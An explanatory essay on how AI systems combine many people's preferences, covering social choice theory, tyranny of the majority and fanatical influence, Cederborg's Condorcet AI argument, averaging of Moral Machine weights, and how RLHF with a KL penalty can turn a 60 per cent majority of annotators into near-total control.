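# Tyranny of the majority and fanatical influence when AI systems aggregate human preferences

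## What it means to combine many people's preferences

Preference aggregation is the combining of several people's wishes into a single choice or ranking. Voters do it in elections, and families do it when they plan a holiday. An AI system that serves many people has to do it whenever those people want different things and the system can do only one of them. A chatbot with millions of users has one default way of handling a contested moral question, and a system that allocated a city's hospital appointments would have to put some patients ahead of others. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, his Nobel lecture, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) asked how anyone can reach a cogent judgement about what is good for a society when its members differ so much in what they want and how they live. This question is the subject of social choice theory, which the French mathematicians Borda and Condorcet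 founded in the late eighteenth century and the American economist Kenneth Arrow put into its modern form in 1951.

### Rankings, strengths and rules

An ordinal preference ranks a person's options, such as x above y and y above z. A cardinal preference also measures the distances between them. It gives each option a utility, a number for how good the option is for that person. The gap between two utilities is the intensity of the preference, meaning how strongly the person prefers one option to the other. As with a temperature scale, the zero and the unit are conventions, but the ratio between two gaps does not depend on them. Economists usually define these gaps using gambles. If someone is indifferent between y for certain and an even chance of x or z, then y lies halfway between x and z on that person's scale.

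*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that many human preferences are incomplete because the values behind them have no common measure, and that giving each option a single number misrepresents the person in those cases. Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to preference. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on machine learning from human preferences, gives the example of someone who eats Doritos whenever they are in the pantry but would rather eat better food. Most of the theory on combining preferences ignores both problems and assumes that preferences are complete and truthful.

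An aggregation rule is a procedure that takes the preferences of several people and returns one choice or ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* treats such a rule as a function that assigns a social decision to every possible combination of votes. For two options, let vᵢ be 1 if person i votes for the first option and −1 if that person votes for the second. Majority rule chooses the first option when v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ is above zero and the second when it is below zero. Each vote counts equally, regardless of how much the voter cares. With three or more options, majority rule compares them in pairs, and an option that beats or ties with every rival is a Condorcet winner.

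A social welfare function is an aggregation rule that scores each option from the utilities it gives to the people affected. The best known is the plain sum, W(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x), where uᵢ(x) is person i's utility from option x. It goes back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, a contemporary of Condorcet, and the economist John Harsanyi later supported it with a theorem. (Arrow used "social welfare function" for something else, a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective ranking, and writers on voting often follow him.)

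Adding up people's utilities requires interpersonal comparisons, which majority rule does not need. An interpersonal comparison is a judgement about whether one person gains or loses more from a change than another. People's choices between gambles cannot provide these comparisons, because they show only how the gaps on one person's scale compare with each other. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten would not change any of their choices.

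For several decades most economists refused to make such comparisons. Sen traces the refusal to the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins and others persuaded the profession that the comparisons had no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", Robbins wrote. That left economists with each person's ranking and with the Pareto comparison, on which a change is an improvement if it makes everyone better off. Arrow then proved how little anyone can build from rankings alone. Where there are at least three options, no rule can meet all of the following conditions:

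- it turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking;
- it follows any preference that everyone shares;
- it decides between two options only by how people rank those two;
- it makes nobody a dictator.

Sen took Arrow's theorem as a reason to bring back information that had been excluded. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, likewise call richer information the most promising escape from Arrow's result. According to the Nobel Prize press release on Sen's award, nothing worthwhile could be said about inequality without comparing people's well-being. Robbins's doubt about such comparisons still has some force, since nobody can measure two people's utilities in the same unit. But people constantly make rough comparisons, and a rule that uses none of them gives a mild dislike the same weight as a ruined life.

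### Three options for 100 people

Suppose 100 people share one AI system, which has to adopt one of three policies. Suppose also that their utilities are comparable and that zero marks the same level for everyone. Sixty of them slightly prefer policy A to policy B, while the other forty strongly prefer B to A. Policy C does almost nothing for anyone except one of the forty, who wants it enormously.

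| Option | Each of the sixty | Each of thirty-nine of the forty | The remaining one | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 220 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 9 | 480 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,049.5 |

A wins every pairwise majority vote, beating B by 60 to 40 and C by 99 to 1, so it is the Condorcet winner. Majorities can sometimes prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, a well-known defect of majority voting that Condorcet discovered. There is no such cycle here. B also beats C by 99 to 1, so the majority ranking is A, B, C.

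Summing the utilities reverses the ranking. A scores 60 × 3 + 40 × 1 = 220. B scores 60 × 2 + 40 × 9 = 480. C scores 99 × 0.5 + 1,000 = 1,049.5, and one person's utility makes up about 95 per cent of that total. C would still have the largest sum even if that person's utility were 431 instead of 1,000.

On the gamble reading of utility, the 1,000 means that this person would give up a guaranteed B for a 1 per cent chance of C and a 99 per cent chance of A. This preference is extreme, but it does not by itself show that the person gains more than the others lose. Dividing this person's three utilities by ten changes none of their choices or the votes, but C's sum falls to 149.5 and B leads with 471.9. The case for C therefore depends entirely on comparing utilities between people, which the case for A does not require.

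Many people looking at the table would choose B. Compared with A, it gives each of the 60 people one unit less and each of the 40 people eight units more. Compared with C, it leaves 99 people better off. It is also the only option that nobody ranks last.

Defenders of majority rule and defenders of the sum can both object to B. A defender of majority rule can reply that the sixty have votes worth as much as anyone else's. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that one person, one vote can embody the value of equality, and that democratic procedures can give a decision legitimacy because people have endorsed it. A defender of the sum can reply that if the one person really gains 991 units when C replaces B, perhaps because C ends years of agony, that gain exceeds the others' combined loss of 421.5, and that anyone who still prefers B may doubt the figure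 of 1,000.

Survey evidence gives some support to B over C. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) asked American adults to pick the "best compromise" among three health proposals that affected three groups of equal size. In one scenario, the first proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $51 for one group and by $1 for each of the other two. The second cuts it by $1 for the first group and by $101 for each of the others, and the third cuts it by $51 for everyone. The second proposal has the largest sum of the groups' gains, and the third has the largest product.

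In a set of scenarios where the sum and the product favor different options, participants chose the product's option in 116 to 165 of 216 answers, depending on which charts they saw, and the sum's option in 24 to 38. The word "compromise" may have encouraged them to choose the product's option, since it suggests an even split. The gains also ranged only from 1 to 101, which is much narrower than 0.5 to 1,000. The study did not test majority rule as an alternative, so it is less direct evidence on the choice between A and B.

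The two rejected options illustrate two failures. Tyranny of the majority occurs when a majority's preference prevails over a minority's far weightier interests, either on one grave matter or repeatedly. Option A is a small example, because forty people each give up eight units so that sixty can each gain one. *Justice After Identity* (2026) describes the same danger in AI systems, which can reflect majority values while placing serious burdens on minorities.

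Fanatical influence is a failure in which a small share of people decides the outcome because their preferences are extreme. C is the example here. Moore and colleagues use the word "fanaticism" for the sum's tendency to favour the strong opinions of minorities. Philosophers also use it for a parallel problem, in which a person is unsure which moral theory is true and the theory with the most extreme claims dominates their decision.

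The obvious fix for each failure risks causing the other. The forty lose under majority rule because it doesn't count how strongly people feel, but if strength of feeling counts without limit, the one person wins. Can a rule protect the forty without letting the one person decide?

### When nobody chooses a rule

Developers can train an AI system on many people's preferences without specifying an aggregation rule. The most prominent method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two model outputs for the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that scores outputs to predict which ones people prefer. They then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes the aim as preference matching, in which the reward model estimates what a user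 is presumed to want.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard method of learning from human feedback treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared truth. When annotators disagree because they value different things, combining their judgments into a single score settles the conflict between those values. Under idealised conditions, it does so by a voting rule called the Borda count. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) calls the pooling of feedback from diverse sources an opaque or flawed form of aggregation. Some developers replace part of the human feedback with a "constitution", a written list of principles against which a model judges outputs, but someone must still decide whose principles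 to include.

The choice of rule can matter even when everyone's preferences are fixed and known. Conitzer and colleagues give a case in which 23 voters rank three alternatives and three respectable voting methods elect three different winners:

- The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, and the highest total wins.
- Instant runoff removes the alternative with the fewest first places and counts again.
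- Ranked pairs looks at the majority votes between pairs, finds that they run in a circle, and drops the narrowest of them.

All three methods use only the rankings from the same ballots. A developer who uses the software's default method is still choosing the winner.

A cautious designer might try to have the system act only where people agree. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) proposes a similar standard, under which an AI system is socially aligned if its choices fit the social preferences that can be clearly established. The paper acknowledges that where a society genuinely disagrees, its preferences don't tell the system what to do. For the 100 people, the standard might rule out C, which 99 of them like less than either A or B, but it doesn't settle the choice between A and B. The system will still do something, and if it keeps the existing policy, the people who prefer that policy get their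 way.

Giving a compromise answer is no more neutral. *Justice After Identity* points out that a single moderate answer can hide groups of people whose values are incompatible, and a system that always gives the middle answer follows a rule that some of those groups would reject. Gabriel concludes more generally that designers cannot set aside normative questions when they build AI systems. A developer who declines to decide how much the forty people's eight units count against the sixty people's one therefore lets the training procedure, or the status quo, determine the answer.

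## When majority rule becomes tyranny of the majority

Most people who lose a vote have no complaint except that they lost. If a town votes 60 to 40 to paint its bridge green, nobody has tyrannised the forty who wanted blue. Among the 100 people choosing a policy for their AI system, the forty who preferred B have a better complaint, because they had far more at stake than the sixty who outvoted them. Unequal stakes may therefore turn a defeat into tyranny. It could also matter that the same people lose every time, or that the vote affects a basic interest such as physical safety, a livelihood or the freedom to practise a religion. Writers on democracy often treat these conditions as one, but each can hold without the others.

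### From Madison to Dahl

In *Federalist Paper #10*, a 1787 newspaper essay defending the proposed American constitution, James Madison was mainly concerned with what a majority might vote about. He defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, whose shared passion or interest runs against other people's rights or the lasting interests of the community. Voters can defeat a minority faction at the polls, but a majority faction wins the vote, and Madison feared that it would then act as judge in its own case. When a legislature taxes one group more than another, he wrote, the larger party saves every shilling that it loads onto the smaller one. This problem does not depend on how strongly anyone feels.

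The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy In America*, whose first volume appeared in 1835, gave more attention to whether a minority's defeat is permanent. (The textbook chapter *Alexis de Tocqueville's Perspective from France* credits him with popularising the phrase "tyranny of the majority" and John Adams with using it first.) American parties accepted the majority's right to rule, he observed, because each hoped to use that right later. An aristocracy has no such hope, since it could win the majority over only by giving up the privileges in dispute. He thought that the United States had no permanent division of this kind yet, which overlooks the roughly two million people then enslaved there, though he discusses them elsewhere in the book. His example also shows that permanent defeat is not enough for tyranny, since few people today would say that a majority wrongs aristocrats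 by abolishing their privileges.

Tocqueville also worried that people wronged by the majority could not appeal to public opinion, the legislature, the executive or a jury, because the majority forms or controls all of them. He claimed that America had no sure barrier against such abuses, though he did not claim that they were frequent. He attributed the restraint he saw to the country's circumstances and customs more than to its laws.

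In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill was mainly concerned with which matters society may decide at all. He argued that a society practises tyranny when it issues wrong orders, or any orders "in things with which it ought not to meddle". It can do so through social pressure, without a vote or a law. Mill warned that social pressure carries lighter penalties than the criminal courts but leaves people fewer means of escape.

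In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the American political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether majority rule still makes sense when a minority prefers its alternative much more passionately than the majority prefers the opposite. He thought this case was the nearest modern counterpart to what Madison feared, but he doubted that any constitutional rule could deal with it. Observers can't see how strongly people feel, only what they do and say, and the institutions that restrain American majorities do not single out people with strong feelings. The Senate, for example, gives extra weight to voters in small states regardless of how much they care.

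Strong feeling is also a poor test of who deserves protection. Slaveholders in the American South cared intensely about keeping slavery, but a majority that abolished it against their wishes would not have tyrannised them. The enslaved people had far more at stake, and a count that left them out would have wrongly favoured the slaveholders. The test should weigh the interests of everyone affected. A large imbalance between the two sides' interests seems necessary for tyranny, but it is not enough when the matter is small, such as when a few devoted swimmers lose a vote on a pool's opening hours. The loss must also be grave or repeated.

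### The case for majority rule

None of this counts against majority rule in general, and for a choice between two options no other rule treats voters and options so evenly. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that only majority rule meets these conditions:

- it always gives a result, which may be a tie;
- it ignores who cast which vote (anonymity);
- it favours neither option, so that swapping the options on every ballot swaps the result (neutrality);
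- if an option is tied or ahead and one voter shifts towards it, that option wins outright (positive responsiveness).

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of people on each side matters. If equal numbers of people support the two options, neutrality requires a tie, because swapping the options leaves the numbers unchanged. If some people who had abstained then vote for one of the options, positive responsiveness means that the first extra vote breaks the tie and further votes keep that option ahead. The option with more votes therefore always wins.

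Suppose that 51 of 100 people form a permanent bloc and vote together against the other 49 on every question. All of May's conditions still hold, and the 49 lose every time. The theorem doesn't exclude this because it covers one decision at a time and its voters report only which option they prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. Anonymity stops a rule from discounting anyone's vote because of who they are, but it also prevents the rule from adjusting for the fact that the same people lost last time.

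A rule that required 60 votes for any change would stop the bloc from imposing new harms. It would also break neutrality by favouring the status quo, and the 49 would need 60 votes to end any existing policy that harmed them. Anthony McGann's *The Tyranny of the Supermajority* (2002) gives the example of the United States Senate, where opponents blocked civil rights for racial minorities by using the rule that ending a debate takes more than a simple majority.

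The 49 also get little comfort from having equal votes, because they cannot change the result by voting differently, while two members of the bloc can change it by switching sides. Dahl argued in a later book, *Democracy and Its Critics*, that a majority cannot rightly strip a minority of its political rights, because doing so would destroy the democratic process on which the majority's own claim rests. This is a good argument for protecting political rights, but the 49 may keep all of those rights and still lose on everything else.

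Defenders of majority rule can reply that coalitions usually shift. *Federalist Paper #51*, which historians now generally attribute to Madison, argues that a large republic contains so many interests and sects that an unjust majority is unlikely to form. McGann adds that when majorities are unstable, the losers have a reason to keep taking part, since they need only a few new partners to overturn a decision. A minority can also support proposals it mildly dislikes in return for help on the one it cares about most, which makes majority rule respond to strength of preference. But a permanent majority bloc needs no partners, so it has no reason to trade with the 49.

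The remaining defence goes back to James Mill, John Stuart Mill's father. It holds that majority rule approximates the utilitarian choice, the one with the largest sum of utilities, when people's preferences are about equally strong. Suppose that m of n people favour a change and gain g each on average, while the other n − m lose l each on average. The change raises the sum when

m × g > (n − m) × l, or equivalently l/g < m/(n − m).

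So people need not all care equally, as long as the two sides care about equally on average. But the smaller the majority, the less those averages can differ before majority rule picks the smaller sum. At 90 to 10, it picks the larger sum unless the average loser has more than nine times as much at stake as the average winner. At 60 to 40 the limit is 1.5 times, which is why policy A, with stakes of eight to one against it, could beat B in the vote and fall far behind it in the sum. At 51 to 49 the limit is about 1.04 times.

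Even when the bloc and the minority have equal stakes, maximizing the total benefit is only a weak reason to let the bloc win every time. Suppose a bloc of 51 people and a minority of 49 face 100 decisions, each of which gives one unit to everyone on the winning side. If the bloc always wins, the total is 51 × 100 = 5,100. If the bloc wins 51 decisions and the minority wins 49, the total is 51 × 51 + 49 × 49 = 5,002. Sharing the decisions lowers the total by about 2 per cent and gives each person in the minority 49 units instead of none.

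### An AI that obeys 51 per cent

Thomas Cederborg, in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, an online essay, asks what a solid majority could do through a very powerful AI. He imagines a "Condorcet AI", which works out what billions of people would want under some process of idealised reflection and then chooses by a rule that satisfies the Condorcet criterion. The criterion requires the rule to choose a Condorcet winner that beats every rival outright. Garrabrant (2022), in *Voting Theory Introduction*, puts this in symbols: option c must win with probability 1 if, for every other option d,

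P(v(c) > v(d)) > ½,

where v is the utility function of a randomly chosen voter.

Suppose that 51 per cent of people agree about everything, and that they all have a mild preference, other things being equal, for the AI to hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. Call their favourite outcome h. A randomly chosen voter prefers h to any rival outcome d with a probability of at least 0.51, so the AI must choose h. The condition depends only on the direction of each preference, not on the size of the gap between v(h) and v(d), so the AI must choose h even if the majority barely cares and the minority would give almost anything to avoid it.

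Cederborg's argument also covers a weaker condition, the lottery Condorcet criterion, which requires an option to win only if a majority prefers it to every lottery over the options. This condition lets a rule reject some bad winners. For example, three people might each want to be leader, but prefer having no leader to having a rival lead, and prefer drawing lots for the post to having no leader. Having no leader beats each candidate by two votes to one, yet all three prefer the draw. But no lottery can beat h, because the 51 per cent regard h as the best possible outcome, so h must still win.

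Cederborg does not think the criterion is this dangerous in ordinary elections. Voters elect people to offices with limited powers, and formal and informal checks restrain the winners. Nobody can suddenly start oppressing 49 per cent of a country without facing losses or risks. A narrow majority with only a slight preference for persecuting its opponents will not vote for a policy that would lead to civil war. An AI powerful enough to overcome all resistance would remove that deterrent, so the majority's slight preference would be enough for it to vote for persecution.

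Madison was also confident in large republics because a majority with a common motive would still have to discover its own strength and act together, and he thought that people with dishonourable aims would distrust one another. A Condorcet AI would remove these obstacles, since nobody in the majority would have to organise, take a public position, carry out an order or even know that they were in the majority. Cederborg suggests that solid majorities may also matter more among idealised preferences than among actual voters, especially if many people value sharing the majority's values for its own sake.

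Cederborg considers making the majority less certain of victory. If the delegates negotiating on people's behalf expected the vote to be decided by chance, a majority with little to gain would back down at once. But he argues that this remedy creates a different danger by giving bargaining power to people who want to harm others.

### How plausible are the premises?

The idea that 51 per cent of humanity literally agrees about everything is very hard to believe. Lasting blocs do exist on a smaller scale. The Ulster Unionist Party held a majority in Northern Ireland's parliament from 1921 until Britain suspended that parliament in 1972. But even members of a disciplined party disagree about a great deal, and a powerful AI would choose among outcomes that differ in countless ways.

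The argument also works with less agreement. Suppose that a majority would like the AI to harm a certain group, whatever else it does, but its members disagree about everything else. For any outcome that spares the group, the majority prefers an otherwise identical outcome that includes the harm, so the outcome that spares the group cannot be a Condorcet winner. Any Condorcet winner must therefore include the harm. However, when people disagree about many things at once, majority preferences often run in cycles and there is no Condorcet winner. The criterion then neither requires nor forbids the harm, and the result depends on how the particular rule handles cycles. This version of the argument has a less certain conclusion but is much more realistic, not least because the victims can be a small unpopular group instead of nearly half of humanity.

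It would be odd to have only a mild preference for something as extreme as hurting billions of people as much as possible. Many people who would enjoy a small misfortune for their opponents would recoil from that, and reflection might weaken the wish further. Cederborg says that it is common to value hurting others for its own sake, and mentions the view that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell, but he doesn't estimate how many people would still want this after reflection. The derivation doesn't require malice, though. It also applies if 51 per cent gain a slight convenience from a policy that ruins the other 49 per cent and give that ruin no weight. Such indifference seems far more common than a wish to torture.

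Even without the risk of civil war, a majority that has an AI use resources to hurt people gives up whatever else the AI could have done with them. A mild preference for harm would therefore lose to any better use the majority could find. This sacrifice could become very small for an AI with vast resources, and the argument does not apply where the harm is a by-product of something the majority wants anyway. A majority also has a reason to restrain itself if it may lose next time, and the parties Tocqueville described accepted defeat because they expected another chance. An AI that made one irreversible decision would remove that reason for restraint, while one that consulted people again every few years, and could undo what it had done, would restore some of it.

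A commenter on the essay disputes that anyone would give such an AI unlimited power, arguing that developers will prefer AI that follows instructions because it is easier to build and would serve their own goals rather than everyone's. Cederborg replies that an instruction-following AI might be only the first step, and that a coalition of governments could later use it to build one that answers to all of humanity, though both positions are guesses about politics. The AI's power mainly affects how much damage a narrow majority can do, since the Condorcet criterion favours that majority in a weak system too.

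The Habermas machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, is already a modest example. It helps groups find a statement that expresses their common ground. A language model drafts 16 statements, the system predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule called the Schulze method selects one. After four rounds, the members themselves rank the four selected statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), Chooi, Gölz and colleagues object that because this method satisfies the Condorcet criterion, it readily overrides a minority to satisfy even a slight majority.

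They imagine a language model that writes a neutral summary 99 per cent of the time and otherwise insults a minority. Suppose it drafts 99 neutral statements and one insulting one, and voters regard the neutral ones as interchangeable. The Schulze method is designed so that near-identical options neither help nor hurt each other, so it treats the 99 as one. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions did influence the winning statements in their experiments, but Chooi and colleagues point out that this finding holds only on average and doesn't guarantee influence for any particular group.

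Their alternative, the proportional veto core, gives every group blocking power in proportion to its size. A group that makes up a share t of the members can block a statement if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − t of the possible statements to it. In the example, neutral statements make up 99 per cent of the possibilities, so any group larger than 1 per cent that prefers them can block the insult. This protection depends on how often the language model writes insulting statements. If 60 per cent of its statements were equally insulting, a minority of 49 per cent would prefer only the 40 per cent that were neutral, but it would need to prefer more than 51 per cent to block the insult. The veto also uses only rankings, so a group with a trivial objection can block as much as a group of the same size that faces ruin.

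## How averaged preferences and pooled feedback favour the majority

A voting rule such as the Schulze method gives a majority its way by design. Machine-learning researchers more often combine preferences by averaging them. A minority of 30 per cent can then have much less than the 30 per cent influence one would expect from an average. The usual way of training chatbots favours the majority even more, and can give 60 per cent of people almost complete control.

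### Averaging answers from the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was an online project that asked millions of people how a self-driving car should behave when it cannot avoid killing someone. A participant might have to choose between saving several young passengers and saving two elderly pedestrians. Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to turn the answers into a rule for the car. They describe each outcome's features with a list of numbers, x. For each participant, they estimate a list of weights, θ, that gives the outcome the participant prefers a higher score. The score, θ · x, is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. They then average the weights across all participants, and the car picks the outcome with the higher score under the averaged weights.

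*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies the averaging step in a population with two groups. The minority makes up a share α of the population, and everyone within a group has the same weights. This assumption keeps the analysis clear and isn't a claim about real groups. Each list of weights can be pictured as an arrow of length 1, so the groups differ only in the direction of their arrows.

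Suppose that dilemmas come from every direction equally often. Two arrows then disagree on a share of dilemmas equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Arrows at right angles disagree half the time, and opposite arrows disagree every time. The averaged arrow lies between the two groups' arrows. When both groups prefer the same outcome, so does the average, which means that it departs from the majority only in disputed cases, and there it sides with the minority. Therefore

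minority's share of disputes = (angle between average and majority) ÷ (angle between the two groups).

When preferences are averaged, the more two groups disagree, the smaller the share of disputes the minority wins. If a majority of 70 per cent has the arrow (1, 0) and a minority of 30 per cent has the arrow (0, 1), at right angles to it, the average is (0.7, 0.3). This lies 23.2 degrees from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 23.2/90, or about 26 per cent, of disputes. If the groups' arrows are 150 degrees apart, the average is (0.44, 0.15), only 18.8 degrees from the majority's, and the minority wins 18.8/150, or about 12.5 per cent. The minority's share approaches 30 per cent when the groups nearly agree, and it is zero when they are exactly opposed, because the average then points the same way as the majority's arrow.

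However, a count of disputes does not show how much each one matters. The average favours the minority's choice whenever 0.3 times the minority's gap in scores exceeds 0.7 times the majority's, which means the minority has more than 7/3 times as much at stake. Averaging is equivalent to summing everyone's utilities after scaling each person's vector to the same length.

Let 1 mean that a group gets its way on everything and 0 mean that it does as well as it would from coin tosses. Weighting each dispute by its stakes then changes the conclusion at 90 degrees, where averaging gives the minority 0.39 and control of a random 30 per cent of decisions would give it 0.30. At 150 degrees, averaging is worse for the minority, giving it −0.66 compared with −0.31 for random control. The minority therefore has a strong complaint when the groups are sharply opposed, but a fairly weak one when they merely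 care about different things.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) fitted weights to people's choices in four datasets. People's weights pointed in different directions in the Moral Machine data and in judgements about chatbot responses. In the data on kidney allocation and charitable food distribution, people mostly agreed on the direction and differed in how strongly they felt. Averaging is much less worrying in those two cases, at least among the people in the datasets.

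### When groups report strategically

So far, both groups have reported their true arrows. Feffer and colleagues also let each group try to move the average closer to its true arrow by reporting any arrow of length 1. (The fixed length stops the groups from exaggerating how strongly they feel.) They prove that whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that puts the average exactly on the majority's true arrow.

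In the right-angled example, the minority's honest report pulls the average sideways by 0.3. If the majority reports an arrow rotated 25.4 degrees from its true one, away from the minority's, it pulls the average back by 0.7 × sin 25.4°, which is also 0.3. The sideways pulls cancel, so the average points in the majority's true direction. The minority can't cancel the majority's pull in the same way, because its weight is only 0.3 against the majority's 0.7.

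A pure Nash equilibrium is a pair of definite reports that neither group could improve on by changing its own report alone. In any such equilibrium, the average equals the majority's true arrow, since otherwise the majority would change its report, so the minority loses every dispute. Such an equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is below 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share. This limit is about 155 degrees for a minority of 30 per cent and about 125 degrees for one of 45 per cent.

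Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group wouldn't need to coordinate, only to know the direction of the average and the relative sizes of the groups. Someone answering a few dilemmas on a website probably wouldn't know even that, and they report choices, not weights. Total defeat for the minority is best read as a limit that a population could approach if people organised and expected their answers to affect how real cars behave. The 26 and 12.5 per cent figures don't depend on anyone answering strategically.

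### Medians and lotteries

A few false reports usually move a median less than an average, so medians are a natural alternative. Feffer and colleagues consider taking the median of each weight separately, a rule under which no individual can gain by lying. But if there are two groups and the members of each share the same weights, the majority supplies more than half of the reported values for every weight, so the median equals the majority's value. The majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest, which makes the median worse for the minority than the average. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reported weight vectors, also equals the majority's vector, and people can sometimes manipulate it.

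Randomised dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences, does better on both counts. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if the lottery picks them, and then they want it to be accurate. A 30 per cent minority has a 30 per cent chance of deciding. Among the 100 people choosing a policy for their AI system, A would win with probability 0.60, B with 0.39 and C with 0.01.

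The philosopher Allan Gibbard, who analysed such lotteries in the 1970s, nevertheless called them unattractive because they leave too much to chance and ignore everyone except the person drawn. Others doubt that one person's views should settle a major question for everyone, and people may trust their colleagues' judgement more than a random stranger's. The seriousness of these objections depends on how often the lottery is held. If a single draw fixes a car's ethics for good, the minority gets everything or nothing, but if there is a new draw for each decision, the minority gets its way in about 30 per cent of disputes over time. That comes close to sharing decisions, which majority rule fails to do when the same group is always in the minority.

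Randomised dictatorship also does not account for how strongly people hold their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the average welfare it produces can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible. This happens when a small group has a very strong preference and an overwhelming majority has a weak preference the other way, because the majority usually wins the draw. They did not find this pattern in their four datasets, where the rule lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare.

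### How 60 per cent becomes 98 per cent

In RLHF, a small majority among the annotators can grow when developers train the AI system to score well on the fitted reward model.

The standard reward model assumes that the probability of preferring output y to output z depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators prefer answer P to a contested question, 40 per cent prefer answer Q, and everyone marks the answer they prefer. With enough comparisons, the best-fitting model predicts P with probability 0.6, which requires a reward gap of

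r(P) − r(Q) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

No information has gone missing yet, as anyone who knows the gap can work back to the 60–40 split. Next, developers train the system to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same system before this stage of training. The penalty is a weight λ multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the best possible solution to this problem:

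probability of answer y ∝ (its probability under the reference model) × e^(r(y)/λ).

If the reference model gives P and Q equal probability and λ is 0.1, the odds of P against Q are e^(0.405/0.1) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The trained system therefore gives the majority's answer about 98 per cent of the time.

Training with a neutral reference model raises the majority's odds to the power 1/λ. At λ = 1, the system would give each answer as often as annotators chose it. At λ = 0.1, a 51 per cent majority gets its answer about 60 per cent of the time, and a 55 per cent majority about 88 per cent. A majority does not always overcome a strong starting bias in the reference model. If that model gave answer P only 1 per cent of the time, training at λ = 0.1 with a 60 per cent majority for P would raise this to about 37 per cent.

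Developers include the penalty because, as Rawat explains, a system trained without it learns to exploit errors in the reward model and earns high scores for bad outputs. But the penalty's weight also determines how much of the minority's view survives. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same ideal solution and therefore the same effect. The 98 per cent figure depends on the illustrative weight of 0.1, and real training stops short of the ideal solution. But if a developer sets the finished system to always give its most probable answer, the figure rises to 100 per cent.

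Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if the deployed system chooses between two answers with the same probabilities that the fitted model predicts, RLHF has the same effect on people's welfare as answering each question by picking a random annotator and following that person's choice. This would give the minority its 40 per cent. For a neutral reference model, the condition holds when λ = 1. Pooled feedback can therefore work much like a lottery among annotators until training shifts the probabilities further towards the majority's answer.

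### Comparisons record direction, not intensity

Even a system that reproduced the 60–40 split would not capture the reasons for it. The label on a comparison records only which output someone preferred, and it is the same whether that person was nearly indifferent or cared a great deal.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Poorer students may then miss information that would have made college affordable, while richer students are spared only a small inconvenience. If 80 per cent of customers are well off,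 leaving the grant out lowers total welfare whenever each poorer student would benefit more than four times as much from the information as each richer student benefits from its absence.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always rank options by their average utility, even with unlimited data. In the choice between policies A and B, sixty people prefer A by one unit and forty prefer B by eight, so B has the larger total utility. If the sixty preferred A by eight units and the forty preferred B by one, A would have the larger total, but every label would be the same. Any method that uses only the labels must therefore choose the same policy in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

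This proof assumes that people always mark the option they prefer. Real annotators make mistakes, probably more often when they hardly care. If so, their inconsistency gives some information about how strongly they feel. Suppose that the forty always mark B but the sixty, for whom the difference is slight, sometimes mark B by accident. B gets more than half of the labels, and wins, if the sixty make this mistake more than one time in six. This would be an odd safeguard for minorities to rely on, because clearer instructions and more careful annotators would weaken it.

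### What the Borda result means

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a reward model trained on pooled feedback ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average probability that an output beats another one chosen at random. This result assumes unlimited data, uniformly sampled pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any output any score. For the three policies, 60 per cent of people prefer A to B and 99 per cent prefer A to C, so A averages 79.5 per cent. B averages 69.5 per cent and C averages 1 per cent.

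The ranking here is the same as under majority rule, but that depends on which options people see. Suppose there is a fourth policy, B′, which everyone ranks immediately below B. A now beats B and B′ among 60 per cent of people and C among 99 per cent, an average of 73 per cent. B beats A among 40 per cent, B′ among everyone and C among 99 per cent, an average of about 80 per cent. B has overtaken A, although nobody's view of A or B has changed. An inferior copy of A would have strengthened A instead. Pooled feedback can therefore help or hurt a minority, depending on which outputs developers show annotators.

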